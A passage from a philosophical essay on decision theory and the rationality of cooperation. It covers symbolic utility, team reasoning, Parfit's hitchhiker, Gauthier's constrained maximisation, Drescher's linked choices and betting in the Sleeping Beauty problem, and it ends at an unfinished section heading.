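In the donation game, helping rather than not helping has a causal score of −*c* for a selfish player and an evidential score of *rb* − *c*. She therefore helps if *W*<sub>e</sub> × *rb* > *c*. Nozick thinks that cooperation is clearly rational in a dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 1,000, mutual defection gives each 1, a lone defector gets 1,001 and a lone cooperator gets 0. This is a donation game with a benefit of 1,000 and a cost of 1, plus 1 for each player. If the correlation is perfect, any evidential weight above 1/1,000 is enough for her to cooperate. He thinks that defecting is rational when mutual cooperation gives each player only 3, a lone cooperator loses 200 and a lone defector gains 500,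 unless the players have special ties or know a lot about each other.

Nozick also doubts a popular argument for cooperating with an equally rational player. According to this argument, two such players will reach the same conclusion, so they can rule out the outcomes in which they act differently and choose the better of the remaining two, which is mutual cooperation. He replies that the players may have to consider all four outcomes to reach the same conclusion, in which case they could both conclude that they should defect.

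He considers whether causal and evidential theorists disagree about facts or about values, and rejects the question because it assumes that they share a single formula containing only probabilities and utilities, so any disagreement must be about one or the other. They could instead disagree about the weights or about which terms belong in the formula. This supports the idea that some disagreements about choice are not really disagreements about value.

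### Symbolic utility

Nozick's full formula has a third term, *W*<sub>s</sub> × symbolic utility. An act has symbolic utility when it stands for something the agent values and she gives the act some of that thing's value. For a compulsive hand-washer, washing may stand for removing guilt, and duellists risked death because duelling symbolized their honour. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating may stand for being a cooperative person. Defecting can also have symbolic utility for someone who sees it as a sign of being rational and unsentimental.

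It is hard to say whether symbolic utility belongs with values or with choice. Nozick puts it with choice because, he says, the utility is of the familiar kind and the difference lies in how the act is connected to what has utility. An act may cause something good, be evidence of it, or symbolise it. On his view, the symbolic term is another way of relating acts to what an agent already wants, much like a supposition rule.

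He gives several reasons for not adding symbolic utility to the payoffs. What an act symbolises depends on the whole payoff table, since cooperating stands for cooperativeness only because defecting was available and tempting. Symbolic utility also need not shrink in proportion to probability, because a one-in-ten chance of reaching a goal may not symbolise the goal at all. And if an agent's reasons for an act affect its utility, including that utility in the outcomes gives her new reasons, which change the utility again, and so on.

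Sen's polite guest already showed that an outcome can include the menu from which somebody chose it, so the dependence on the table is not a strong reason. Stefánsson and Bradley allow people to have desires about chances that don't increase in proportion to those chances, so the point about probability is not decisive either. The regress is more serious, and it resembles Schwarz's case of the person who wants not to maximise expected utility. But it arises only when the utility of an outcome depends on the agent's reasons for acting. Someone who simply likes to have cooperated when she could have defected can have an ordinary utility for that.

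Nozick distinguishes between a person who pursues a goal symbolically and one whose goal is the symbolic connection itself, which she pursues by ordinary means. Suppose a player wants to be on record as having cooperated, whatever else happens. Cooperating causes this, so a causal reasoner can include it among the outcomes, and it is one of the things she values. Another player wants the poor to be better off, and supports a policy that symbolizes helping them even though she knows it doesn't help. Her goal is an ordinary one, but she connects her acts to it differently. If that way of connecting them isn't a mistake, it belongs to her theory of choice.

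Symbolic utility remains after a player sees the other's move, though it may change. Nozick suggests that cooperating means less as a symbol when the other player has defected, and less still if he has done so repeatedly. By this test, symbolic utility resembles concern more than evidential reasoning, since a player can still express what kind of person she is after she knows all the facts.

### Reasoning as a team

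In the usual way of reasoning about a game, each player looks for her best reply to what the others will do. Some economists think that cooperation involves a different way of reasoning. According to the theory of team reasoning, which Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed, a member of a group can ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" She finds the combination of acts that is best for the group, then does her part in it. Two players who reason this way cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Sugden adds that a team reasoner needs some assurance that the others are reasoning as a team too, so she need not cooperate with a known defector.

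The standard argument for the theory uses a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose High or Low. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. High seems obviously right, but a player who looks for her best reply can conclude only that she should choose High if the other player does, and Low if the other player does. A team reasoner sees at once that the two of them do best by both choosing High.

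Concern for the other player doesn't help in Hi-Lo. The players always get equal payoffs, so a concern weight of *a* multiplies every payoff by 1 + *a* and leaves the problem as it was. This is a good reason to think that team reasoning isn't the same as caring about the group.

In John Roemer's theory of Kantian optimisation, each player in a symmetric game also asks a different question, namely which act she would most like everyone to take. Roemer extended the idea to people in different positions, such as fishers who share a lake but have different boats. Each fisher would usually ask whether to fish 10% more while the others carry on as before. Roemer's fishers ask whether they would like everyone to fish 10% more. They are in equilibrium when nobody would like everyone to scale their fishing up or down by the same factor, and Roemer proved that this prevents overfishing in his model.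 He insists that the fishers' preferences can be entirely selfish, because his theory changes how they optimise rather than what they prefer.

Critics object that such theories only redescribe preferences. In a symmetric game, a Kantian optimiser makes the same choices as *homo kantiensis*, who is an ordinary maximiser with an unusual utility function. Anyone who follows Binmore in putting every motive into the payoffs will say that the supposedly new reasoning is a new set of payoffs. Alger and Weibull refer to the work of Bacharach, Sugden and Roemer as other models of moral motivation, which suggests values rather than reasoning. Hi-Lo doesn't fully answer the objection, because a Kantian preference succeeds where concern for others fails. Against a player who is sure to choose Low, High is worth 2*k* to *homo moralis* and Low is worth 1, so she chooses High whenever *k* is above 1/2.

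Defenders can reply that the redescription puts into the utility function something that the person doesn't want. A fisher wants fish, and she uses the question "What if we all did this?" to decide how to get them. The answer need not be something else she enjoys or hopes for. We can partly check this by asking about outcomes that nobody chooses. Suppose a coin toss will give two players either 3 each, or 4 to the first and nothing to the second. If the first player has a concern weight of 0.6, she hopes for 3 each, which is worth 4.8 to her. If she is a selfish Kantian optimiser, she hopes for the 4. But this question can't distinguish a Kantian optimiser from *homo moralis*, whose utility function covers only strategies and so doesn't rank results that no one brought about.

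We might tell them apart by pointing out to each that her own act won't change what other people do. If she asked "What if everyone did this?" only as a method of getting what she wants, she may decide the method is bad and give it up, whereas if she wants to live by rules that everyone could follow, she can accept the point and carry on as before. This test depends on how she thinks as well as on what she chooses, so anyone who defines preferences by choices can't use it.

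Team reasoning also needs its own standard of value, because a team must know what is best for it. Suppose the temptation payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 7 instead of 5. The players' payoffs then add up to 7 if only one defects and 6 if both cooperate. A team that wants the largest total will have one member cooperate and the other defect, if it can settle who does which, while a team that requires every member to gain will have both cooperate. So even if "What should we do?" is purely a question about how to reason, answering it requires a view on how to weigh one member's payoff against another's.

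Experiments have so far distinguished moral motives from altruism better than from moral reasoning. Friedel Bolle and Peter Ockenfels found in 1990 that individual moral standards explained people's choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma better than altruism did. Alger and Weibull note that many people in laboratory games say they wanted to "do the right thing". That explanation is consistent with *homo moralis*, but also with Kantian optimisation or team reasoning.

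## Keeping a promise that no longer pays

A selfish evidential reasoner stops cooperating once she has seen the other player's move. Promises often put people in this position because one side has to act first.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver is a stranger. He offers her a large reward for driving him home, but he can't pay until they get there. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows he won't pay. The driver can tell, so she leaves him there.

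Philosophers call this case Parfit's hitchhiker, and in many versions a hitchhiker who isn't rescued dies. Suppose a rescue is worth 1,000,000 dollars to the hitchhiker, the reward is 1,000 dollars, and the driver judges correctly 99% of the time whether she will pay. A hitchhiker who will pay can expect 0.99 × 999,000 = 989,010 dollars. One who won't can expect 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 dollars. But if she reconsiders in town, keeping the money leaves her 1,000 dollars better off. Under the causal rule she should keep it, because paying can't bring about a rescue that has already happened. Under the evidential rule she should also keep it, because she already knows she was rescued and paying would give her no further evidence of it. The driver will therefore usually predict that an agent who applies either rule afresh in town won't pay, and will leave her to die in the desert.

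Parfit argues that she can't simply decide, while still in the desert, to pay, because nobody can decide to do what she knows she won't do. A causal reasoner who would commit herself in advance to taking only one of Newcomb's boxes would also gladly hand over her watch as security, or swallow a pill that made her honest. The hitchhiker's trouble is that she has no such way to commit herself.

### Two kinds of hitchhiker who pay

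Some agents pay because of how they choose. The philosopher Edward McClennen distinguished sophisticated choosers from resolute ones. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will prefer at each later stage and considers only plans she expects to carry out. She expects not to pay, so she can't plan to, and the driver leaves her behind. A resolute chooser treats having adopted the best plan as a reason to carry it out, so she plans to pay and then does.

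A functional decision theorist pays for a different reason. The driver judged her by modelling how she decides, so when she imagines refusing to pay in town, she also imagines the driver refusing to help in the desert. Schwarz traces the theory's verdicts to the idea that we should judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent. Paying is clearly rational by that standard.

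The resolute chooser has more to explain, because she has to say why an old plan should outweigh her present judgement. In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn proposes that a planner should ask whether her future self will have a better or worse point of view than her present one. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens to corrupt his judgement, whereas someone who expects to learn more should usually leave the decision to her later self. When the hitchhiker reaches town, her judgement is uncorrupted, she has forgotten nothing, and she knows one more fact than before, so distrust of her later judgement can't be her reason for binding herself. She has to say that the plan was valuable because it left her later self no discretion.

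Other agents pay because of what they value. If the hitchhiker thinks breaking a promise is as bad as losing 5,000 dollars, she will pay the 1,000 even though she reasons causally and considers only the future. The driver can tell this from her face as easily as he could tell that she had resolved to pay.

Both kinds of hitchhiker get home, but small changes to the story separate them. In the table, neither has a reputation to protect.

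| The driver | A selfish agent who is resolute or follows the functional rule | A causal reasoner who values keeping promises |
|---|---|---|
| Reads her intentions and asks for a promise | Pays | Pays |
| Reads her from a distance, so that she promises nothing | Pays | Keeps the money |
| Can't read anyone and believes every promise | Keeps the money | Pays |

The promise-keeper in the middle row reaches town only if the driver misjudges her. The selfish agent pays whenever being a payer would have got her rescued, even if she never gave her word. If the promise-keeper gave her word, she pays even if no one could have told that she meant it.

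Another test is to suppose that when she reaches town she finds a 50-dollar pill that removes all reluctance to break promises. If she pays her debts only because she dreads feeling guilty, which would be as bad as losing 5,000 dollars, she can pay the driver and lose 1,000, break her promise and lose the equivalent of 5,000, or take the pill, break her promise and lose 50. She takes the pill. If she minds breaking the promise itself just as much, the pill doesn't help. Judged by what she cares about now, taking it and keeping the money would be as bad as losing 5,050 dollars, so she pays the driver.

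The selfish agent with a binding rule feels no reluctance that the pill could remove. If the pill could also weaken her commitment to her plan, she would refuse it, because taking it would be another way of not paying, and a driver who had foreseen it would have left her in the desert. Offering the pill therefore distinguishes an honest agent from one who fears guilt, but not from one with a binding rule. An observer can tell those two apart by what they do after a lift from the driver who believes everyone. The selfish agent keeps the money without any pill, while the honest one still declines the pill and pays.

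### The dispute over Parfitian filters

Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, argued in 2010 over which explanation fits human beings. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* locates morality in the decision rule. In its version of the story, a perfect predictor finds a dying traveller and rescues him only if he will later hand over one cent. They never speak. The essay calls any situation that only such payers survive a Parfitian filter, and treats natural selection as one. Parents who made no sacrifices for their children left few descendants, so people alive today are disposed to do some things that bring them no future benefit. The essay suggests that these acts feel to us like things we ought to do.

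The essay then compares two explanations for each case. The traveller who pays may care about the predictor's gain, or he may care only about himself and follow a decision rule that can pass the filter. Parents may value their children's welfare, or they may be selfish and follow a suitable rule, and the same goes for prisoners who won't betray their friends. According to the essay, the two explanations predict the same behaviour, and the selfish one makes fewer assumptions because we have to assume in either case that the filter shaped the survivors.

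A commenter preferred to assume that natural selection gave people a more or less standard decision theory and then tuned their utility functions, and that it also made people bad at lying and good at spotting lies. "All of morality is there in the utility function," the commenter wrote. On this account, the traveller promises to pay, the driver judges from his body language that he probably means it, and the traveller pays in town because breaking a promise would be worse for him than losing the money. Likewise, parents' utility functions include their children's welfare, and prisoners' include a dislike of informing on each other.

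The essay's appeal to simplicity is weak. One explanation gives the traveller an unusual rule and the other gives him an unusual desire, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that we can't work out which he has by counting assumptions. The explanations also stop being equivalent when people have nothing to decide. A mother hopes that her distant son will recover from an illness, though she can do nothing to help him. If she were selfish, she would have no reason to hope for this, whatever decision rule she followed.

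Probably no known decision rule would make a selfish parent look after her children, either. She exists because her ancestors had certain genes, and nobody modelled her reasoning before deciding to create her, so even the functional rule gives her no reason to make sacrifices for them. Another commenter complained that no decision theory yet proposed had the property the essay needed. Alger and Weibull's model shows how selection can produce parental care by changing what causal reasoners want. The commenters therefore have the better case about parents. Their case about promises is also good, but people who feel indebted to a rescuer to whom they promised nothing must also value gratitude or fairness.

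### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

David Gauthier wanted to justify morality even to people who value none of these things. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier's argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) has two steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to treat similarly disposed people morally, because no other practical option would bring a person more utility in her dealings with them. Second, once she has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

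A straightforward maximiser, in Gauthier's terms, always does what is best for herself, given what others do. A constrained maximiser does her part in a joint strategy if the strategy would be better for her than everyone going their own way, if it gives her roughly what a fair bargain would, and if she expects enough of the others to comply that she will still be better off. She therefore defects against people she recognises as defectors. Unlike the selfish evidential reasoner, she cooperates even when the other person has already cooperated, so others can safely go first.

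This disposition pays only if people can read one another fairly well. Gauthier assumes that we are translucent, so that others can guess our real intentions better than chance but not perfectly. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows how well they need to guess. Let *s* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, *p* the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the probability that a straightforward maximiser fools one of them. In all other meetings both players defect and get 1. The average payoffs are

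constrained: 1 + 2*sp* − (1 − *s*)*q*

straightforward: 1 + 4*sq*.

If half the population is constrained, with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, constrained maximisers average 1.7 and straightforward maximisers 1.4. If *q* rises to 0.4, the averages are 1.6 and 1.8, so straightforward maximisers do better by fooling people. Constraint is better when *p*/*q* is greater than (1 + 3*s*)/(2*s*), where *s* is the constrained share of the population. This threshold is 2.5 when half the population is constrained and 6.5 when only a tenth is, so when constrained maximisers are rare, they need to be very good at telling who else is constrained.

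The terms they keep are those that rational people would agree on if they could bargain beforehand, each knowing her own talents and resources and caring only about her own utility. Gauthier's formula for dividing the gains is one of several rival solutions to bargaining problems. He also restricts what people may bring to the bargain. Under his Lockean proviso, nobody may make others worse off than they would have been without her, except to avoid becoming worse off herself.

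In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) disputes the inference that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber gives up because he can't influence a madman. Taking the drug was rational. But while drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and it is hard to believe that this is rational too, even if the robber didn't need to see it to be convinced that the man was mad.

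In another of Parfit's cases, two people who can't deceive each other live on a desert island. One makes threats to enslave the other, who protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore all threats. Then, in a careless moment, the first threatens to blow them both up unless the other gives him a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. Later he held that we should act on a disposition only while we have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better. Parfit replies that the disposition may have saved the man's life years ago, but that this is a poor reason to act on it now and die, especially if a rescue party has just landed.

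Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is still an advantage. This handles the coconut case, but it also means that it isn't rational for the hitchhiker to keep her promise. Being trustworthy helps her while she is talking to the driver, but no longer helps once she is at the cash machine. She would be better off if the pill made her selfish for just long enough to keep the 1,000 dollars, so on this version of the theory she should take it.

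Gauthier also argued that we should adopt his view of rationality out of self-interest, since people who hold it do better. Shelly Kagan answered that if the ordinary self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's incompatible theory is false, and if the ordinary theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies we should believe.

These are good reasons not to infer that an act is rational because the disposition behind it is useful. They are weaker objections to a functional decision theorist, who doesn't make that inference. She assesses the act of paying itself and disagrees with Parfit about what to suppose when she imagines not paying.

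### Agreements that nobody made

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is happy to pay the driver and doesn't much mind whether anyone calls it rational. His main objection is that Gauthier asks for far more than keeping promises. Suppose an eccentric offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will make you, for the next four hours, tear out a handful of your hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" You would be wise to press it, but Carlsmith is inclined to think you would have no good reason to tear out your hair once you had the money. And if you had foolishly turned the offer down, or never received one, nobody thinks you should tear out your hair just because it would have been wise to commit yourself to it.

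You could rationally have committed yourself to almost any act if someone had made you the right offer. So a principle that requires people to do whatever they would have committed themselves to in some possible situation requires almost any act. Gauthier has to explain why his imaginary bargain should bind people when the eccentric's imaginary offer doesn't. The hitchhiker doesn't raise this problem, because she really was in the desert and the driver really did judge her. Theorists who want agents to choose whole policies from an earlier standpoint also have to specify that standpoint, but the one Gauthier picks is a negotiation that never took place.

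He answered in 2013 that keeping to the terms of the bargain brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. Carlsmith finds this attractive, but points out that the argument was meant to persuade egoists, who need not care whether their society resembles a voluntary association.

The rules of the bargain raise the same question. Carlsmith adapts an example of Gauthier's in which two men, Big and Little, are stranded on an island. Big takes all the fruit and beats Little until he agrees to grow a garden for him. Then Big proposes that the beatings stop and Little work willingly, which would be better for both of them. Under the proviso, Little should hold out for the terms he could have had if Big had never coerced him. But if Little can commit to refusing Big's offer, Big can also commit to refusing Little's. Gauthier excludes threats from the bargain partly because carrying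 them out leaves both sides worse off, so rational people would agree in advance not to make them. This argument requires another imaginary agreement, reached from a standpoint he doesn't specify.

Carlsmith also thinks that the theory gives the wrong reasons. Suppose an egoist beats up a homeless man for fun and gets away with it. On Gauthier's view, the egoist has made a complicated mistake about his own interests, like failing to save for retirement. The victim's pain matters only because it would have led him to demand certain terms. Carlsmith once considered this objection decisive but now gives it less weight. A subjectivist, who thinks that practical reason serves whatever a person cares about, can offer an egoist no other kind of reason. Gauthier also suggests that people who cooperate successfully come to care about one another, as members of an orchestra might. That may well be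 true of humans, but it is a fact about their psychology and doesn't follow from their rationality.

Carlsmith thinks the most serious objection is that the theory protects people only to the extent that they are useful. In a second story, Big and Little can each either make one happy day for himself or give the other two happy days. Big can also make three happy days for himself by burning Little alive. If he cares only about himself, he compares these three days with the two he could get by cooperating, and burns Little. The less Little can offer, the smaller the gain for which Big will kill him. The proviso doesn't help, since it restrains Big only towards people he hopes to cooperate with. Under the theory, a skilled liar also has fewer duties than a clumsy one, because becoming constrained is worthwhile only if others would notice that you weren't.

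### Drescher's linked choices

The computer scientist Gary Drescher tried to include people whom a bargain would leave out. In the lecture *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, which condenses the argument of his book *Good and Real*, Drescher (2009) considers two selfish players who each get 99 dollars if both cooperate and 1 dollar if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 100 dollars and the other gets nothing. He relies on the argument, which Nozick doubted, that equally rational players will reach the same conclusion. If either player were to cooperate, so would the other, so each cooperates for the sake of the other's cooperation even though she doesn't cause it.

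Drescher then relaxes the symmetry. The person I help need not be the person who helps me, because my decision to help one stranger may match another stranger's decision to help me. It may be rational for me to help even if I know that the other stranger has already helped me. He compares this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. Drescher would still leave the thousand dollars, because an agent who would take it would not have found the million there. The argument now starts to resemble the golden rule. Clark observes in *Good and Real*, a review named after Drescher's book, that the resulting ethics rests on enlightened self-interest and on nothing outside the physical world. Clark was not persuaded, at least on a first reading, that it makes sense to act for the sake of something already settled.

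Drescher acknowledges that he has no formal theory of these links, that his argument assumes perfectly rational players who know that they are both perfectly rational, and that it is an open question whether it extends to ordinary people. The payoffs in his game help his argument, because cooperating costs 1 dollar and gives the other player 99. By the condition *rb* > *c*, a correlation just above 1/99 is enough. If cooperating gave the other player only 2 dollars, the correlation would have to exceed 1/2.

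A more serious limit is that the argument covers only choices linked to one's own. Infants and deer don't work out what to do as Drescher's players do, so our choice to help them isn't linked to any choice of theirs to help anyone. Drescher could reply that it is linked to the choices of other people, who may treat us as we treat the weak. Big may one day meet someone who outmatches him as much as he outmatches Little. Big gains two days by burning Little rather than leaving him alone. If the stronger man could take 10,000 days of life from Big, and his choice has a correlation of 0.1 with Big's, then Big has reason enough to spare Little if the chance of such a meeting is more than 1 in 500.

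This reason disappears if everyone knows who is stronger than whom. The strongest man has nobody to fear, so he faces a different problem from everyone else, and his choice isn't linked to theirs. The second strongest fears only the strongest, whose choice doesn't depend on his, so he has no reason to hold back either. The same argument applies to each man in turn, down to the weakest. The argument fails only if people are unsure of their rank, or if they follow a policy they would have chosen before learning it. The second possibility brings back Carlsmith's question of why they should choose as if they didn't know their rank.

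### What self-interest leaves out

If these arguments worked, a wholly selfish person would have reason to keep agreements, to refrain from exploiting people who can recognise an exploiter, and to help strangers whose decisions resemble her own. This covers much of everyday morality, and Carlsmith agrees that ordinary moral life depends more on reciprocity and reputation than philosophers tend to admit. But she would do these things without caring about other people for their own sake, so she would not be sorry to hear that a stranger she could never have helped had died.

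Success would not make axiology unnecessary either. Gauthier's bargainers need to know how much each outcome is worth to them before they can agree on anything, and Drescher's players have to want the 99 dollars. Two agents that care only about making paperclips can honour every agreement between them and fill the world with paperclips. We can't judge from how well they cooperated whether that world is better than one with people in it.

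A follower of Gauthier could respond that no outcome is better overall, only better for one party or another, and that morality is whatever the parties would agree to. That would remove part of axiology, but it is a further claim about value that doesn't follow from the rationality of cooperation. Even then, the theory would need an account of what is good for each party, and it would imply that a deer's suffering matters only if one of the bargainers minds it.

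## Choices made by several copies of one agent

Some decision problems involve several copies of one person, none of whom can tell which copy she is. The best known is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga popularized in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whichever way it lands. If it lands tails, they then give her a drug that makes her forget Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she cannot tell which day it is. The problem is what probability she should then give to heads.

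Halfers say 1/2, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Thirders say 1/3. For all she knows, it is Monday after heads, Monday after tails or Tuesday after tails. The last two must be equally likely, because she has no way to tell them apart. The experimenters could wait until Monday night to toss the coin, so if she learned that it was Monday, she should give heads a probability of 1/2. The first two must therefore be equally likely as well, and each of the three has a probability of 1/3.

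David Lewis defended 1/2 as Beauty's probability for heads and accepted an odd consequence. On his view, she gives 1/2 to Monday after heads and 1/4 each to Monday and Tuesday after tails. If she then learns that it is Monday, her probability for heads rises to (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Other halfers use a different updating rule, which keeps her at 1/2. The dispute continues. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) supposes that Beauty dreams and gives heads 1/2 while dreaming. By principles that Lewis's followers accept, her probability for heads should fall below 1/2 when she then learns that the experimenters have woken her today.

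### Betting on the coin

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she may pay *x* for a coupon worth 1 if the coin fell tails. She cares only about how much money she has at the end of the experiment. Because her wakings are indistinguishable, she is sure she will make the same choice at each. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* compares her position to a Prisoner's Dilemma between a person and her clone.

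If she is a halfer who reasons evidentially, she treats buying now as proof that she buys at her other waking too, if there is one. She expects to lose *x* after heads and to gain 1 − *x* twice after tails:

1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2.

This is positive as long as *x* is below 2/3. If she is a thirder who reasons causally, she counts only the coupon in front of her, because buying it has no effect on what she does on the other day:

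1/3 × (−*x*) + 2/3 × (1 − *x*) = 2/3 − *x*.

She also buys up to 2/3. The other two combinations give different prices.

| Probability of heads | Highest price if she reasons causally | Highest price if she reasons evidentially |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 |

Rachael Briggs argued in 2010 that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers, because the other two pairings lead to guaranteed losses. Suppose a bookie offers a causal halfer a bet on Sunday that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads, and at each waking a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each bet looks fair to her, so she will accept it for a penny's bonus. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and wins 10. If it lands tails, she wins 15 and loses 10 twice. Either way she loses 5, less the bonuses.

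An evidential thirder accepts a different pair of bets. The Sunday bet wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails, and the waking bet loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails. She counts the 5 twice, so she considers the waking bet fair, with an expected value of 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0. She too loses 5 whatever happens.

An observer who sees Beauty pay up to 2/3 can't tell whether she is a causal thirder or an evidential halfer, but a different experiment may distinguish the two. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2017) argues that in a variant of the problem, evidential reasoners can be led to accept bets that together guarantee a loss, whether they are halfers or thirders.

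In one such case, the experimenters wake Beauty on both days, however the coin lands. After tails, one of her rooms is white and the other black, in random order. After heads, one is grey and the other is either white or black, with equal chances. If she wakes in a white room, halfers and thirders agree that heads has a probability of 1/3, since a white room is certain after tails but has only an even chance after heads.

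On Sunday the bookie offers Beauty a bet that wins 6 on heads and loses 5 on tails, and she accepts. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers another that loses 7 on heads and wins 2 on tails. An evidential reasoner in a white room thinks she would make the same choice in a black one, so she expects to win the 2 twice if the coin landed tails. She calculates the bet's expected value as 1/3 × (−7) + 2/3 × 4 = 1/3 and accepts. She then loses 1 overall whether the coin landed heads (6 − 7) or tails (−5 + 4). A causal reasoner counts only the 2 from her current choice, so she calculates 1/3 × (−7) + 2/3 × 2 = −1 and refuses.

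The evidential reasoner goes wrong by counting only some of the choices that resemble hers. She includes the bet she would win in the black room after tails, but not the bet she would have lost in a black room after heads, because she can rule that case out from seeing white walls. She could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in one room is evidence about her choice in the other. But the colour of the walls makes no difference to the bets, so that denial is hard to believe.

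The two pairings also differ when copies need to coordinate. Suppose that after tails Beauty plays Hi-Lo with herself, choosing High or Low at each waking. A causal thirder who expects to choose Low at the other waking will choose Low at this one. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics* mentions failures of this kind as a weakness of the causal pairing. An evidential halfer is sure that her two choices match, so she compares High twice with Low twice and chooses High.

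### How the copies value one another

Problems like Beauty's are called anthropic because they concern what people can infer from their own existence or their place in the world. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) proposes to solve them without settling the probability. He thinks that the usual interpretations of probability fail here. If the experiment is repeated many times and Beauty always guesses tails, she is right in half of the experiments but at two-thirds of her wakings, and the idea of a long-run frequency doesn't determine whether to count experiments or wakings.

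His anthropic decision theory uses only two claims that halfers and thirders both accept: an outsider gives heads a probability of 1/2, and identical copies in identical situations make the same choice. How much the copies will pay then depends on what they value. If they add up everyone's gains, buying is worth −*x* after heads and 2(1 − *x*) after tails, so they will pay up to 2/3. If they average the gains, buying is worth −*x* after heads and 1 − *x* after tails. Its expected value is 1/2 − *x*, so they will pay up to 1/2. A Beauty who cares about nobody's welfare and gives all her money to a single cause will also pay up to 2/3, because the cause gains from both copies' purchases after tails.

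The price changes again if Beauty's average also includes the welfare of people outside the experiment. With *n* such people, buying changes the average by −*x*/(1 + *n*) after heads and by 2(1 − *x*)/(2 + *n*) after tails. The highest price she will pay is 4/7, or about 0.57, with one other person and about 0.65 with ten, and it approaches 2/3 as *n* grows. Armstrong compares this with a familiar difficulty for halfers, whose probabilities can depend on which observers they class with themselves. In his theory, the price depends on whose welfare Beauty includes in the average.

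The same approach explains how someone could bet at extreme odds on a theory without believing it. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, physics leaves open whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A presumptuous philosopher who counts possible observers as thirders do will bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one, before anyone has run the experiment that would settle the question. If philosophers like him make up the same share of observers in either universe, and he adds up all their winnings, he can make this bet while thinking the two universes equally likely, because the larger one would contain a trillion trillion times as many people making it.

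### Selfish copies and linked choices

Selfish copies are harder to deal with, because it isn't clear who a copy's self is. Armstrong imagines a machine that creates both Sleeping Beauty and an otherwise identical Snow White after tails, and only one of them, chosen at random, after heads. He distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about the body called Beauty. A psychologically selfish Beauty doesn't care about Snow White if both exist, but if only one of them exists, she cares about that person, whoever it is. The table shows what buying the coupon is worth to each.

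| What the machine creates | Probability | Physically selfish Beauty | Psychologically selfish Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Beauty alone | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, Snow White alone | 1/4 | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both | 1/2 | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |

The physically selfish Beauty's expected value is 1/2 − 3*x*/4, so she pays up to 2/3. The other Beauty's expected value is 1/2 − *x*, so she pays up to 1/2. Beauty's view of what makes someone the same person can therefore affect her bets in the same way as her view of the probability of heads.

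To get these prices, Armstrong must assume that the copies' choices are linked. In the original problem he can rely on Sunday's Beauty, who would commit both of her later selves to the best price. Even a causal reasoner would do this, since a commitment made on Sunday causes both purchases. If the machine creates the copies from nothing, no earlier Beauty exists, so he assumes that how a problem arose makes no difference to the right choice.

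The case of selfish copies needs a further assumption, because the copies want different things and an earlier self can't simply decide for all of them. Armstrong assumes that agents should choose alike in two problems if the same combinations of choices are possible in both and give each agent the same utilities. He admits that a causal decision theorist could object that this brings in evidential reasoning, but answers that selfish agents would want everyone to follow the principle, so they can think of it as a deal that benefits them all. This is very close to Gauthier's argument, and the causal theorist can make the usual reply that a copy who benefits from the deal may still do better by breaking it.

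Armstrong defines a self-confirming linking for agents who are not identical. This is a restriction on the agents' joint choices that comes true if they both believe it. For example, two identical players who believe they will choose alike do choose alike. If they believe they will choose differently, they reason in the same way from that belief and still choose alike, so the belief is false. An agent who follows Armstrong's theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same. He recommends this for the gains it makes possible and doesn't claim that it is the ideal theory of choice. The theory needs a fair way to divide the gains when the agents' interests differ, and he leaves that open.

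So the theory doesn't reduce choice to value, because it fixes the probabilities and the way choices are linked before showing that the price depends on what the copies care about. If Beauty adds up her gains but is a halfer who treats the other waking's choice as independent of hers, she pays only up to 1/2. Armstrong's results also don't show that 1/2 and 1/3 were never beliefs. Doubling the stakes after tails affects her bets in the same way as doubling the odds of tails, much as the walker's bets on rain could reflect either the chance of rain or her need for a taxi. A thirder can accept all of Armstrong's prices and still think that a Beauty who has nothing to bet on should give heads a probability of 1/3.

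### A dispute about where the question belongs

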